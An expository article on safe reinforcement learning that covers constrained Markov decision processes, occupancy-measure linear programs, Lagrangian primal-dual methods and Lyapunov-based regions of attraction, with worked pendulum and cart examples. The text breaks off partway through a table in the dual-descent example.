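# Constrained Markov decision processes and region-of-attraction estimation in safe reinforcement learning

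## Reinforcement learning, stability and two meanings of safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep the harm it does within set limits, both while it learns and afterwards. Researchers have borrowed two mathematical tools for this from older disciplines. The constrained Markov decision process, from operations research, sets an upper limit on the average harm an agent causes. The region of attraction, from control engineering, is the set of states from which a controlled machine returns to its resting point.

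### States, actions and rewards

A Markov decision process is the standard description of an agent and its surroundings. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a list (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that weights later rewards less than earlier ones.

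"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything that matters for what follows. For a pole balanced on its end, the state must include the angular velocity as well as the angle, because a pole leaning five degrees could be falling or coming back up.

A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from states; π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The measure of a policy is its expected discounted reward,

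J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E averages over the starting state, the random transitions and the policy's own random choices. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. It also shrinks whatever lies far ahead: a penalty for a crash at step 100 counts for 37 per cent of its face value when γ is 0.99, and for less than 0.003 per cent when γ is 0.9. A designer who picks γ is also deciding how much distant harm will weigh.

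The value function Jπ(s) is the same expected total for an agent that starts in a given state s and follows π from there. It satisfies a recursion,

Jπ(s) = E[r(s, a) + γJπ(s′)],

so the value of a state is the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. Many learning algorithms work by adjusting their estimate of the left-hand side towards an observed sample of the right-hand side, one step of experience at a time.

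### Why trial and error does harm

A planner that knows P and r can compute the best policy without taking any actions. A reinforcement learning agent starts without that knowledge and gets it by acting, so it must sometimes explore, that is, take actions that look worse than the best one it has found so far. The simplest method is to pick a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Perkins and Barto used ε = 0.1 in the experiments of *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002). At that rate, the probability that an agent takes at least one random action within 50 steps is above 99 per cent.

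The recipe does not distinguish harmless experiments from ruinous ones. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. An agent with no prior knowledge learns this from the penalty it receives afterwards. They suggest that more sophisticated exploration may be even worse, since an agent that follows a bad plan coherently over many steps can do more damage than one that makes scattered random moves.

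The agent's poor early policies add to the problem of exploration, and as Perkins and Barto point out, performance under many algorithms does not improve steadily during learning. According to Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, reinforcement learning had rarely been used on physical machines outside the laboratory mainly because the algorithms deliver optimal policies only in the long run, and a policy from the middle of training may break the system. Such a policy could crash a robot helicopter, whereas in a video game it would only lose points.

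Engineers can work around this by programming the helicopter to climb whenever it comes too close to the ground, whatever the learned policy would do. Amodei and colleagues accept that such overrides work when there are only a few possible failures and the designers know them all beforehand, but doubt that anyone could list every way an agent running a power grid might fail. Designers can also train the agent in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, though the simulator will differ from the real world in ways that may matter. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, still find that reinforcement learning alone does not guarantee that the system it controls will be stable or satisfy its constraints.

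### Controlled systems and stability

The state of a robot arm or a car consists of continuous quantities such as positions and speeds. Control engineers describe its motion by

x_next = f(x, u),

where x is the list of numbers that makes up the state, u is the control input (a motor torque, say) and f is the dynamics, the law that turns the present state and input into the next state. This is a Markov decision process in which P puts all its probability on a single next state. Engineers call the policy a controller. With u = π(x) the equation becomes x_next = f(x, π(x)), the closed-loop system, which runs by itself from any starting state.

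An equilibrium is a state in which the closed-loop system stays if nothing disturbs it. Engineers usually shift the coordinates so that it lies at the origin, and then f(0, π(0)) = 0. An unpowered pendulum has two equilibria, hanging straight down and standing upright, which differ in stability. An equilibrium is stable if for every distance R there is a smaller distance q such that any motion that starts within q of the equilibrium stays within R of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every motion that starts close enough converges to it. *Aleksandr Lyapunov, the man who created the modern theory of stability* (Hatvani, 2019) illustrates this with a damped pendulum, whose swings die away. Without friction, the hanging pendulum would be stable but not asymptotically stable, since a small push would leave it swinging forever with the same small amplitude. The upright position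 is unstable because even the slightest lean grows.

Asymptotic stability does not specify how close to the equilibrium a system has to start for convergence to be guaranteed, and safety depends on this. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed-loop system converges to the equilibrium. For a self-driving car, Berkenkamp and colleagues liken the equilibrium to driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane. The region of attraction then contains every state, such as partway through a swerve, from which the controller brings the car back.

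The picture to keep in mind is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at its pivot tries to hold upright. Its equation of motion is

m l² θ̈ = m g l sin θ − b θ̇ + u,

with θ the angle from upright, θ̇ and θ̈ its speed and acceleration, m the mass, l the length, g the strength of gravity, b the friction and u the torque of the motor. The motor has a limit, so u must lie between −u_max and u_max. Gravity's torque grows as the rod leans further, and from a standstill the motor can push the rod back up only while m g l sin θ is smaller than u_max. Perkins and Barto set mass, length and gravity to 1 and the torque limit to 0.225. The two torques then balance at sin θ = 0.225, or about 13 degrees. From rest at 14 degrees, full torque in the right direction merely slows the fall.

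This limit also depends on speed. Without friction, and at small angles where sin θ is nearly θ, the equation in the same units becomes θ̈ = θ + u. The sum of angle and speed, z = θ + θ̇, then changes at the rate θ̇ + θ̈ = z + u. Once z is larger than 0.225, this rate is positive even when u = −0.225, so z keeps growing whatever the motor does. The states from which a controller can still stop the fall therefore form a slanted strip, −0.225 < θ + θ̇ < 0.225, in the plane of angle and speed. For example, a controller can save a rod that leans 15 degrees (0.262 radians) but is moving back at 0.1 radians per unit of time, but not one that leans only 5 degrees (0.087 radians) and is moving outwards at 0.2.

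A region of attraction always belongs to a particular controller. No controller can catch the rod from outside the strip, and a poor one will also fail from many states inside it. Some controllers can recover after the rod falls. Perkins and Barto's agents started with the pendulum hanging straight down and swung it back and forth until it had enough energy to reach the top. If a controller does this and then balances the rod, the hanging position is inside its region of attraction. A fall is irreparable only when the fall itself is the damage, as with a walking robot, and the designer decides which states count as failure.

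### Expected harm and recoverable states

"Safe" has two meanings in this literature. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer assigns a cost to undesired states or actions, and a policy is safe if its expected total cost is within a fixed budget. For example, the designer of a balancing robot might assign a cost of 1 to each fall and set a budget of 0.01 per run. Ignoring discounting, a policy under which the robot falls on average once per hundred runs meets this budget exactly, although nobody can predict in which runs it will fall.

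Control engineers usually define safety as membership of a set. Kushwaha and Biron call a system safe if every motion that starts in the set of safe states remains there at all later times. A set with this property is called an invariant set. A certified region of attraction also guarantees that the motion converges to the equilibrium. This kind of safety does not allow a little more harm in exchange for a little more reward. The certificate guarantees recovery from any state inside the certified set, and it no longer applies outside the set, although the machine may well still recover.

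Neither meaning of safety implies the other. A robot arm can converge to its resting position from every state in a large region and still hit a bystander on the way, because convergence concerns only where the motion ends. A policy can also keep its average cost low while occasionally entering states from which no policy can recover.

The two meanings also require different knowledge. Running a policy many times is enough to estimate its average cost. But a region contains infinitely many starting states, so no number of runs can establish that the policy converges from all of them, and a claim about the region has to rely on knowledge of f. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that safe learning in this sense is impossible without assumptions about the dynamics, because if f can jump, a slight change of policy can lead to drastically different behaviour. Other requirements fall between the two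 meanings. Kushwaha and colleagues list limits on the probability of ever failing and limits that must hold at every step, such as the maximum torque a robot's joint can bear.

### When a guarantee holds, and how firmly

A safety guarantee may cover training, the finished policy, or both. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) required both, because a robot should not wreck its own hardware whether or not it is exploring. For an agent trained entirely in simulation, only the finished policy matters. Exploratory actions and learning errors stop when learning stops, but as Perkins and Barto observe, we may still not know whether the learned behaviour is safe in all situations, and in some settings no algorithm can decide this.

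Safe training does not imply a safe result. In one of Perkins and Barto's pendulum experiments, random exploratory actions ensured that the agent would eventually reach its goal, and it did so in all of the first ten learning trials. With exploration switched off, the success rate over the first ten test trials was 96 per cent.

Guarantees also differ in strength. A guarantee in expectation applies to the average over many runs. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every run has the same expected cost as one that incurs 100 in one run out of a hundred and nothing in the others, but people affected by the system may feel very differently about the two policies.

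A high-probability guarantee has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays safe". In the work of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the system is deterministic, and the uncertainty lies in a statistical model of its dynamics, which they fit to noisy measurements. The number δ bounds the chance that the true dynamics fall outside the model's error bars, so δ = 0.01 does not mean that one run in a hundred fails. Every run that starts inside the certified region stays safe if the error bars are right, but if they are wrong, the certificate may be worthless for run after run.

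Perkins and Barto state their safety properties in two versions, "for certain" and "with probability 1". The first covers every possible motion of the system, and random disturbances can make it impossible to guarantee. When they added a Gaussian disturbance to the pendulum's position, no controller could keep the rod near upright forever, because the disturbance has no maximum size and will eventually push the rod out of that region. The same disturbance also ensures with probability 1 that the pendulum will come near upright at some time under any controller, even one that does nothing. This guarantee sets no limit on the waiting time, and they rightly call it very weak. Even a guarantee that holds for certain is proved only for a mathematical model, and Perkins and Barto raise the usual engineering concern about whether the real machine behaves enough like the model.

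### From Lyapunov to safe exploration

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the theory of stability in *The General Problem of Stability of Motions*, the doctoral thesis he defended in Moscow in September 1892. Before him, as Hatvani recounts, people had studied the stability of individual mechanical systems without defining stability exactly. Lagrange had stated that a mechanical system that conserves energy is stable where its potential energy is lowest, and Dirichlet had given a simple proof using conservation of energy. Lyapunov saw that the proof works with any function that behaves like energy along the system's motion. One can check that such a function never rises along the motion without having to solve the equations of motion, but Lyapunov gave no general method for finding one.

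Markov decision processes came out of operations research in the 1950s. The constrained version is often credited to Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which covers a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high. Altman had already worked out the core of the book, the theory for discounted costs, in a 1994 paper, *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*.

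Perkins and Barto applied Lyapunov's method to learning agents in a December 2002 article that is often cited as 2003. They gave the agent a small set of controllers, each of which decreases a Lyapunov function, and let it learn when to switch between them. Because every choice decreases the function, the Lyapunov guarantee holds for virtually any learning algorithm, at any stage of training. However, someone must know the system well enough to design the controllers before learning begins.

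Safe exploration became an AI safety term in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues named it as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. They judged it arguably the most studied of the five. The approaches they listed include limiting the probability of very large negative rewards and letting an agent explore freely inside a region where it can recover from even the worst action. Most of the work on Lyapunov methods in reinforcement learning that Kushwaha and Biron review dates from 2017 or later. Over roughly the same years, the constrained Markov decision process became the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning, according to Kushwaha and colleagues.

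## How costs and budgets encode a safety requirement

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with a second number attached to every state and action. Besides earning the reward r(s, a), the agent incurs a cost C(s, a), and the designer sets a budget d for the expected discounted total of that cost,

J_C(π) = E[C(s₀, a₀) + γC(s₁, a₁) + γ²C(s₂, a₂) + …].

The agent's problem is then to

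maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A designer can give each hazard its own cost and budget. A policy is feasible if it stays within every budget, and if the budgets are too tight there may be no feasible policy. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) writes the problem in this form and considers only stationary policies, which choose an action from the present state alone. Under mild technical conditions at least one optimal policy is stationary, so the restricted set still contains an optimal policy.

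The expected cost J_C has the same form as the expected reward J, so an algorithm that can estimate J can estimate J_C with the same recursion. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this is one reason the formulation is popular.

### Turning a hazard into a number

The simplest cost is an indicator, which is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere. For the inverted pendulum, the designer might assign a cost of 1 to every step at which the rod leans more than 30 degrees. If the rod spends a steady share f of its steps beyond that angle, the discounted cost is J_C = f/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a designer who will accept the rod leaning that far on 2 per cent of steps should therefore set the budget to d = 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2.

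Many hazards can be described by a limit on a physical quantity. Examples from Kushwaha and colleagues include the distance between a car and the nearest obstacle and the dose in radiation therapy. The designer can assign a cost of 1 to each step on the wrong side of the limit (an indicator cost) or a cost equal to the size of the excess (a graded cost), such as max(0, torque − limit) for a robot's joint. The indicator assigns the same cost to a torque just over the limit as to one that breaks the joint. With the graded cost, ten small excesses may add up to the same cost as one large one. Both let the agent exceed the limit at some steps as long as the expected total cost stays within budget, which is a weaker requirement than a limit on every step.

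A designer could also put the hazard into the reward as a large penalty. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, argue against this using the example of a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The reward is the plant's yield. A large penalty for explosions will generally make the agent avoid them, but the designer does not know what probability of explosion will result, and it seems wrong to weigh human lives against yield in a single sum. Geibel and Wysotzki prefer to set an acceptable probability of explosion and let the agent maximise yield under that limit.

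### The linear program over occupancy measures

If there are finitely many states and actions and the transition probabilities are known, a CMDP can be written as a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. Standard solvers handle such problems efficiently. J(π) is not linear in π, because changing the action in one state alters how often the agent visits all the others. The linear program therefore optimises the visit frequencies directly, and the policy is calculated from them afterwards.

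The occupancy measure of a policy is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to 1, so ρ(s, a) is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The expected totals follow by multiplying each share by its reward or cost:

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a),
J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ ρ(s, a) C(s, a).

Both are linear in ρ. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses this scaling. Kushwaha and colleagues define ρ in the same way but leave the factor 1/(1 − γ) out of the totals. The omission doesn't matter in the objective, but in the budget constraint it lets the agent incur 1/(1 − γ) times the intended cost.

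Not every table of shares belongs to a policy, because the agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. To write this down, split the sum over t into the first step and all the later ones. The first step contributes (1 − γ)μ(s), where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. Each later visit to s follows a visit to some state s′ with some action a′ one step earlier, and the delay of one step brings in a factor γ. Hence, for every state s,

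Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′),

where the sum on the right runs over all s′ and a′. This is the flow constraint. Any table of non-negative numbers that satisfies it in every state is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. The linear program is to maximise J over all such tables with J_C ≤ d.

The policy then follows by division,

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′),

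with the sum over all actions a′ in s. It is the fraction of the time in s during which the agent takes action a. In a state that the agent never visits the denominator is zero, and any action will do.

The linear program has one unknown for every state-action pair, which limits its use. A pendulum with angle and speed each divided into 100 steps, and ten possible torques, gives 100,000 unknowns, which is manageable. A robot whose state has twelve quantities, each divided the same way, has 10²⁴ states. Achiam and colleagues therefore treat linear programming as the solution for finite problems with known models and look for other methods for high-dimensional control.

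### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Take a cart with a single state and two actions. "Fast" earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, "slow" earns 0.4 at no cost, γ is 0.9 and the budget is 2. The flow constraint reduces to ρ(fast) + ρ(slow) = 1, so the whole problem lies in one number p, the probability of going fast:

J = 10 × (p + 0.4(1 − p)) = 4 + 6p,
J_C = 10p.

The budget allows p up to 0.2, and p = 0.2 gives a reward of 5.2. A deterministic stationary policy must either always go fast or always go slowly. Always going fast costs 10, five times the budget, so the best such policy within the budget always goes slowly and earns 4. Randomising adds 1.2 to the reward because it lets the agent use the whole budget.

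An ordinary Markov decision process never needs randomisation, but a constrained one can, because each budget adds a constraint to the linear program. If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible set, where there are no more non-zero unknowns than constraints. Here the constraints are one flow equation per state and one inequality per budget. Each visited state needs at least one action with a positive share. That accounts for the flow equations, so each budget allows at most one extra action. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) that with M constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With a single budget, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions, however many states there are. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for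 Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) shows that for long-run averages, K constraints never require randomising in more than K states.

An agent that tracks the time step can rely less on randomness. The cart could go fast for its first two steps and slowly after that, which gives a discounted cost of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and a discounted reward of 5.14 without any randomization. For long-run averages with one constraint, a round-robin policy from the 1989 article is optimal. For this cart, that would mean going fast at every fifth step.

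Feinberg and Shwartz also proved that there is always an optimal policy that randomises only before some step and is deterministic and stationary from then on. One such policy for the cart goes slowly for steps 0 to 14, goes fast at step 15 with probability 0.71, and goes fast at every later step. Its discounted cost is 2 and its reward is 5.2, the same as for the policy that goes fast one time in five. The designer who set the budget may not have meant to allow a policy that ends up going fast at every step.

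### The difficulty of doing without randomness

There are still good reasons to want a deterministic policy. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, illustrates the problem with random behavior using a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Deterministic policies are also easier to predict, which helps agents that have to coordinate.

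But the best deterministic policy is much harder to find than the best randomised one. Feinberg showed in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) that the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves it in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. His proof links it to the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a map of n towns and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

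A simplified version shows the link. The towns are states and the roads are actions, and the agent receives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 whenever it is in its starting town, and nothing elsewhere. A deterministic stationary policy takes the same road out of a town every time, so the agent ends up in a loop. If the loop contains k towns including the starting one, reward and cost both total 1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + … = 1/(1 − γᵏ), which gets smaller as the loop gets longer. A budget of 1/(1 − γⁿ) therefore rules out every loop through the start with fewer than n towns. Requiring a reward of at least 1/(1 − γⁿ) rules out the policies under which the agent never returns to the start, since their total reward is only 1. Any policy that remains is a round trip through all n towns. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) restates the hardness result for both finite and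 infinite horizons.

Finding a feasible deterministic policy, if one exists, is still easy with a single budget, because the agent can ignore the reward and minimise the cost, which is an ordinary Markov decision problem. McMahan reports that even finding a feasible one becomes NP-hard with two or more budgets.

McMahan avoids the hardness for a single constraint by accepting a nearly optimal policy. His agent minimises cost while earning at least a required reward, instead of maximising reward within a cost budget. It tracks the reward it still has to earn along with the state, and at each step divides that amount among the possible next states. Rounding these amounts limits how many different values the algorithm must consider. The resulting policy is deterministic and within budget, and its reward falls short of the best by no more than a chosen tolerance. The computing time is polynomial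 in the size of the problem and in the inverse of the tolerance. This result settled a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. The method still needs a known model.

### Haviv's example

Apart from the role of randomisation, constrained problems differ from ordinary ones in that they can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state the agent may reach later. Much of reinforcement learning relies on this principle because it lets an algorithm solve a problem state by state. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that the only optimal policy of a constrained problem may violate it.

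Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce his example. It uses long-run averages instead of discounted totals, and the agent may spend at most 12.5 per cent of its steps, in expectation, in bad states. From the start, the agent has a probability of one half of entering a region where it earns nothing and spends 20 per cent of its steps in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where it makes the only decision in the problem. Action a earns $10 a step, while action b earns $20 a step with 10 per cent of steps in bad states.

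Judged from y alone, b is the better choice, since it pays twice as much as a and its 10 per cent of bad steps is within the limit. But the constraint applies to the expected share of bad steps from the start, which under b is 0.5 × (20 + 10) = 15 per cent, so b is forbidden and the optimal policy takes a. An agent at y must therefore give up $10 a step because it could have ended up on the other branch, where 20 per cent of steps are bad.

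Chong and colleagues preserve a form of the principle by changing the constraint at y. The unlucky branch uses 0.5 × 20 = 10 of the 12.5 percentage points. That leaves 2.5 points for a branch with probability one half, so the limit at y is 5 per cent, and a is optimal under that limit. Haviv instead considers the form of the constraint to be the problem, and points out that the problem disappears if the limit applies to each realised run rather than to the average over runs.

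Which of them is right depends on what the budget represents. If it limits the total harm done by a fleet of a thousand machines, the five hundred that do less harm offset the others, and the limit of 5 per cent is sensible. If it limits what one machine may do to the people around it, the harm it might have done elsewhere is irrelevant to them.

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, take the second view. Their example is a robot that reaches a narrow passage near people, where an average cost computed at deployment gives little assurance of safety. They require the expected future cost to stay below a limit after every history that can occur. Stationary policies no longer suffice under this requirement. Suppose the agent starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and moves on to s₃, where one action earns 1 at a cost of 1 and the other does nothing.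 If the limit on future cost is 0 from s₁ and 1 from s₂ and s₃, a stationary policy must never take the first action. An agent that remembers where it started can take it after s₂, and earns γ/2 on average. Finding even a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard under these constraints, but Gan and Mandal give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding nearly optimal policies with memory if those policies may exceed the limits by a small chosen amount.

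### Discounting and the probability of failure

The cart that goes slowly for fifteen steps and fast from then on can stay within its budget because discounting makes late costs small. The effect is worse when the cost represents a single catastrophe. If the designer assigns a cost of 1 to a failure that ends the run, and γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to fail at step 200 has an expected discounted cost of 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.134. A budget of 0.15 therefore permits this policy, even though it looks like a 15 per cent limit on the chance of failure.

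*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) interprets the discounted failure cost as the probability that the machine would fail before the run ended, if every step carried a probability 1 − γ of ending the run for reasons unrelated to the task. For γ = 0.99, such a run would last 100 steps on average, and only 13.4 per cent of runs would reach step 200. If the real machine operates for longer than that, the discounted cost understates its risk. Geibel and Wysotzki note more generally that the discounted risk is never larger than the true risk and gives more weight to errors in the near future.

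Their remedy is to drop the discount. They make every error state terminal and charge a cost of 1 once, as the agent leaves it for a final resting state where nothing further happens. With γ = 1, the total cost of a run is 1 if the run contains a failure and 0 if it does not, and the average of such a quantity is the probability that it equals 1:

E[C₀ + C₁ + C₂ + …] = Pr(failure at some time),

where C₀, C₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps. A budget of 0.01 now means a 1 per cent chance of failure. The failure has to be terminal for this to be exact. If the machine can fail repeatedly, the sum is the expected number of failures, which is at least as large as the probability of one or more. A budget on that number still limits the probability, but more strictly than the designer asked for.

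For a run of fixed length, a designer can keep the discount and shrink the budget. A first failure at any step up to T has a weight of at least γᵀ, so J_C is at least γᵀ times the probability of failure by step T, and a budget of δγᵀ keeps that probability at or below δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an equivalent correction. For δ = 0.01, T = 200 and γ = 0.99, the budget is 0.00134. This is safe but stricter than necessary, since it also rules out a policy that fails at the first step with probability 0.005 and never afterwards, even though that is well within the 1 per cent limit. No choice of budget removes the mismatch between discounted cost and failure probability. In general, according to *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021), a limit on a probability cannot be rewritten as a discounted constraint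 without changing which policies are feasible.

Giving the cost a discount factor closer to 1 than the reward's makes later failures count for more, but distant ones are still heavily discounted. With a factor of 0.999, certain failure at step 200 counts as 0.82, but certain failure at step 2,000 counts as only 0.135. When the two factors differ, there may also be no stationary optimal policy, and Geibel and Wysotzki warn that their learning algorithm, which weighs reward against risk, may then oscillate instead of converging. Setting both factors to 1 avoids this but requires, roughly, that every run eventually ends.

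Discounting reward and risk by different factors may cause little trouble in practice. Geibel and Wysotzki tested their algorithm on a grid of 36 squares, 11 of them error states along two edges, with a 21 per cent chance at each move that the agent slips in a wrong direction. They discounted the reward by 0.9, left the risk undiscounted and allowed a failure probability of 0.13. The policy with the highest reward exceeded that limit when the agent started from two of the 25 ordinary squares, but their algorithm settled on a policy that stayed within it from all 25. They got the same policy when they used discounted risk for learning and the true risk to decide when to stop increasing the weight on reward.

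## Solving the constrained problem with Lagrange multipliers

The linear program needs a known model and a manageable number of states, and a learning agent often has neither. It does have good algorithms for maximising a single reward. Lagrange's method makes them usable by putting a price λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The Lagrangian L subtracts λ from the expected return for every unit of expected cost above the budget d and adds λ for every unit below it. For a fixed λ, λd is constant, so maximising L over policies is an ordinary Markov decision problem with the reward r(s, a) − λC(s, a).

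### The right price

The dual function D(λ) is the largest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. For a policy within budget, J_C(π) − d is zero or negative, so L(π, λ) is at least J(π). For every λ, D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best reward within budget. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this bound, and it has only one unknown per budget. D is convex because it is the maximum of functions that are linear in λ, so gradient descent on D cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

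For the cart that goes fast with probability p, with reward 4 + 6p, cost 10p and budget 2, the Lagrangian is

L = 4 + 2λ + (6 − 10λ)p.

If λ is below 0.6, the best choice is p = 1 and D(λ) = 10 − 8λ. If λ is above 0.6, the best choice is p = 0 and D(λ) = 4 + 2λ. The two lines meet at λ = 0.6, where D is 5.2, the reward of the best policy within budget. This value of λ is also the reward gained from an extra unit of budget. Raising the budget from 2 to 3 lets p rise from 0.2 to 0.3, which increases the reward from 5.2 to 5.8.

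Picking λ by hand amounts to putting a penalty in the reward, and Paternain and colleagues warn that tuning such weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself. In the dual approach, the designer sets d and the algorithm searches for λ.

### Why the duality gap is zero

In many optimisation problems, even the smallest D(λ) is above the best achievable value, and the difference is called the duality gap. Paternain and colleagues proved that a constrained Markov decision process has no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its budget (Slater's condition). For finite problems this follows from the linear program, but their theorem also covers continuous states and actions.

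The result is not obvious, because J is not a concave function of the policy. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that an agent earns 1 if it goes right twice in a row and nothing otherwise. "Always right" earns 1 and "always left" earns 0. A policy that averages their action probabilities goes right with probability 1/2 at each step, so it earns 1/4 on average, less than the 1/2 that concavity would require.

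Averaging the occupancy measures instead does give 1/2. Only "always right" reaches the second decision, so the averaged measure assigns all the time there to the action "right". Dividing the time assigned to each action by the total time in that state gives a policy that tosses a coin at the first step and always goes right at the second.

Let F(d) be the best reward under budget d, and take the best policies for two budgets d₁ and d₂. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so any weighted average of these policies' measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. Reward and cost are linear in the measure, so that policy's reward and cost are the same weighted averages of the original policies' rewards and costs. Hence the best reward for a budget between d₁ and d₂ is at least the corresponding average of F(d₁) and F(d₂), which makes F concave. A concave curve has a straight line that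 touches it at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. The slope of this line is the Lagrange multiplier at which the upper bound equals F(d).

Slater's condition ensures that the optimal multiplier is finite. If a policy with reward J₀ stays ζ below the budget, then D(λ) is at least J₀ + λζ, so the optimal λ is at most (F(d) − J₀)/ζ. For the cart, always going slowly earns a reward of 4 and stays 2 units below the budget, so the optimal λ is at most (5.2 − 4)/2 = 0.6. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat the slack ζ as a measure of how difficult a problem is, since a small slack allows a very large multiplier.

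### The added error of a neural policy

A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. Suppose it can come within ε of any policy, meaning that in every state the differences between the action probabilities add up to at most ε. These differences build up over time, because an agent that acts slightly differently also ends up in different states. Paternain and colleagues show that the occupancy measures then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. They bound the resulting loss in the dual problem by

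(B₀ + λ_ε B) · ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ and B are the largest reward and cost of a single step and λ_ε is the right price for a slightly tighter budget.

This formula is correct if reward and cost are measured as discounted averages, (1 − γ)J and (1 − γ)J_C. For the totals J and J_C, it needs a second factor of 1/(1 − γ). For example, suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it falls, no constraint is binding, and the network cannot reduce the probability of falling below 0.001 per step, so ε = 0.002. With γ = 0.99, a policy that never falls earns 100 and the network's best policy earns 91, a loss of 9. The printed formula limits this loss to 0.2, which is too low, and the second factor raises the limit to 20.

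Paternain and colleagues also concede that most networks used in practice are not flexible enough for the theorem to apply, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. If the cart's speed were continuous, a single bell curve could not put 20 per cent of its weight on "fast", 80 per cent on "slow" and nothing in between.

### The primal-dual loop

The standard algorithm adjusts the policy and the price in turn:

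1. Start with some price, usually λ = 0.
2. Train the policy on the reward r − λC.
3. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost J_C.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size, and go back to step 2.

Step 4 raises λ when J_C exceeds the limit d and lowers it when J_C is below d. This is gradient descent on D, because the slope of D at λ is d − J_C for the policy that maximises the Lagrangian at that λ. If step 2 runs until the policy is optimal for the current λ, the method is called dual descent. That takes a lot of computation, so primal-dual methods usually improve the policy by only about one gradient step before updating λ again.

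Paternain and colleagues compared solving step 2 exactly with taking a single gradient step, using a grid world where the shortest route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge. The agent had to avoid that bridge with 99 per cent probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved step 2 exactly, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single gradient step, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. They also grouped squares and required the policy to be the same within each group. Coarser groups increased the gap, and with the coarsest the agent could not learn a successful policy.

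The loop requires little new code. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a programmer can turn a standard policy-gradient algorithm into a constrained one by replacing its advantage estimate, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average, with the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. The textbook also warns that λ and the policy can oscillate, which is a serious problem.

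### The price cycles and the policy never settles

The cart shows the problem in its purest form. Let dual descent use a step size of 0.1 and start from λ = 1.25:

| Price λ | Best policy | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | always slow | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1.05 | always slow | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.85 | always slow | 0 | −0.2 |
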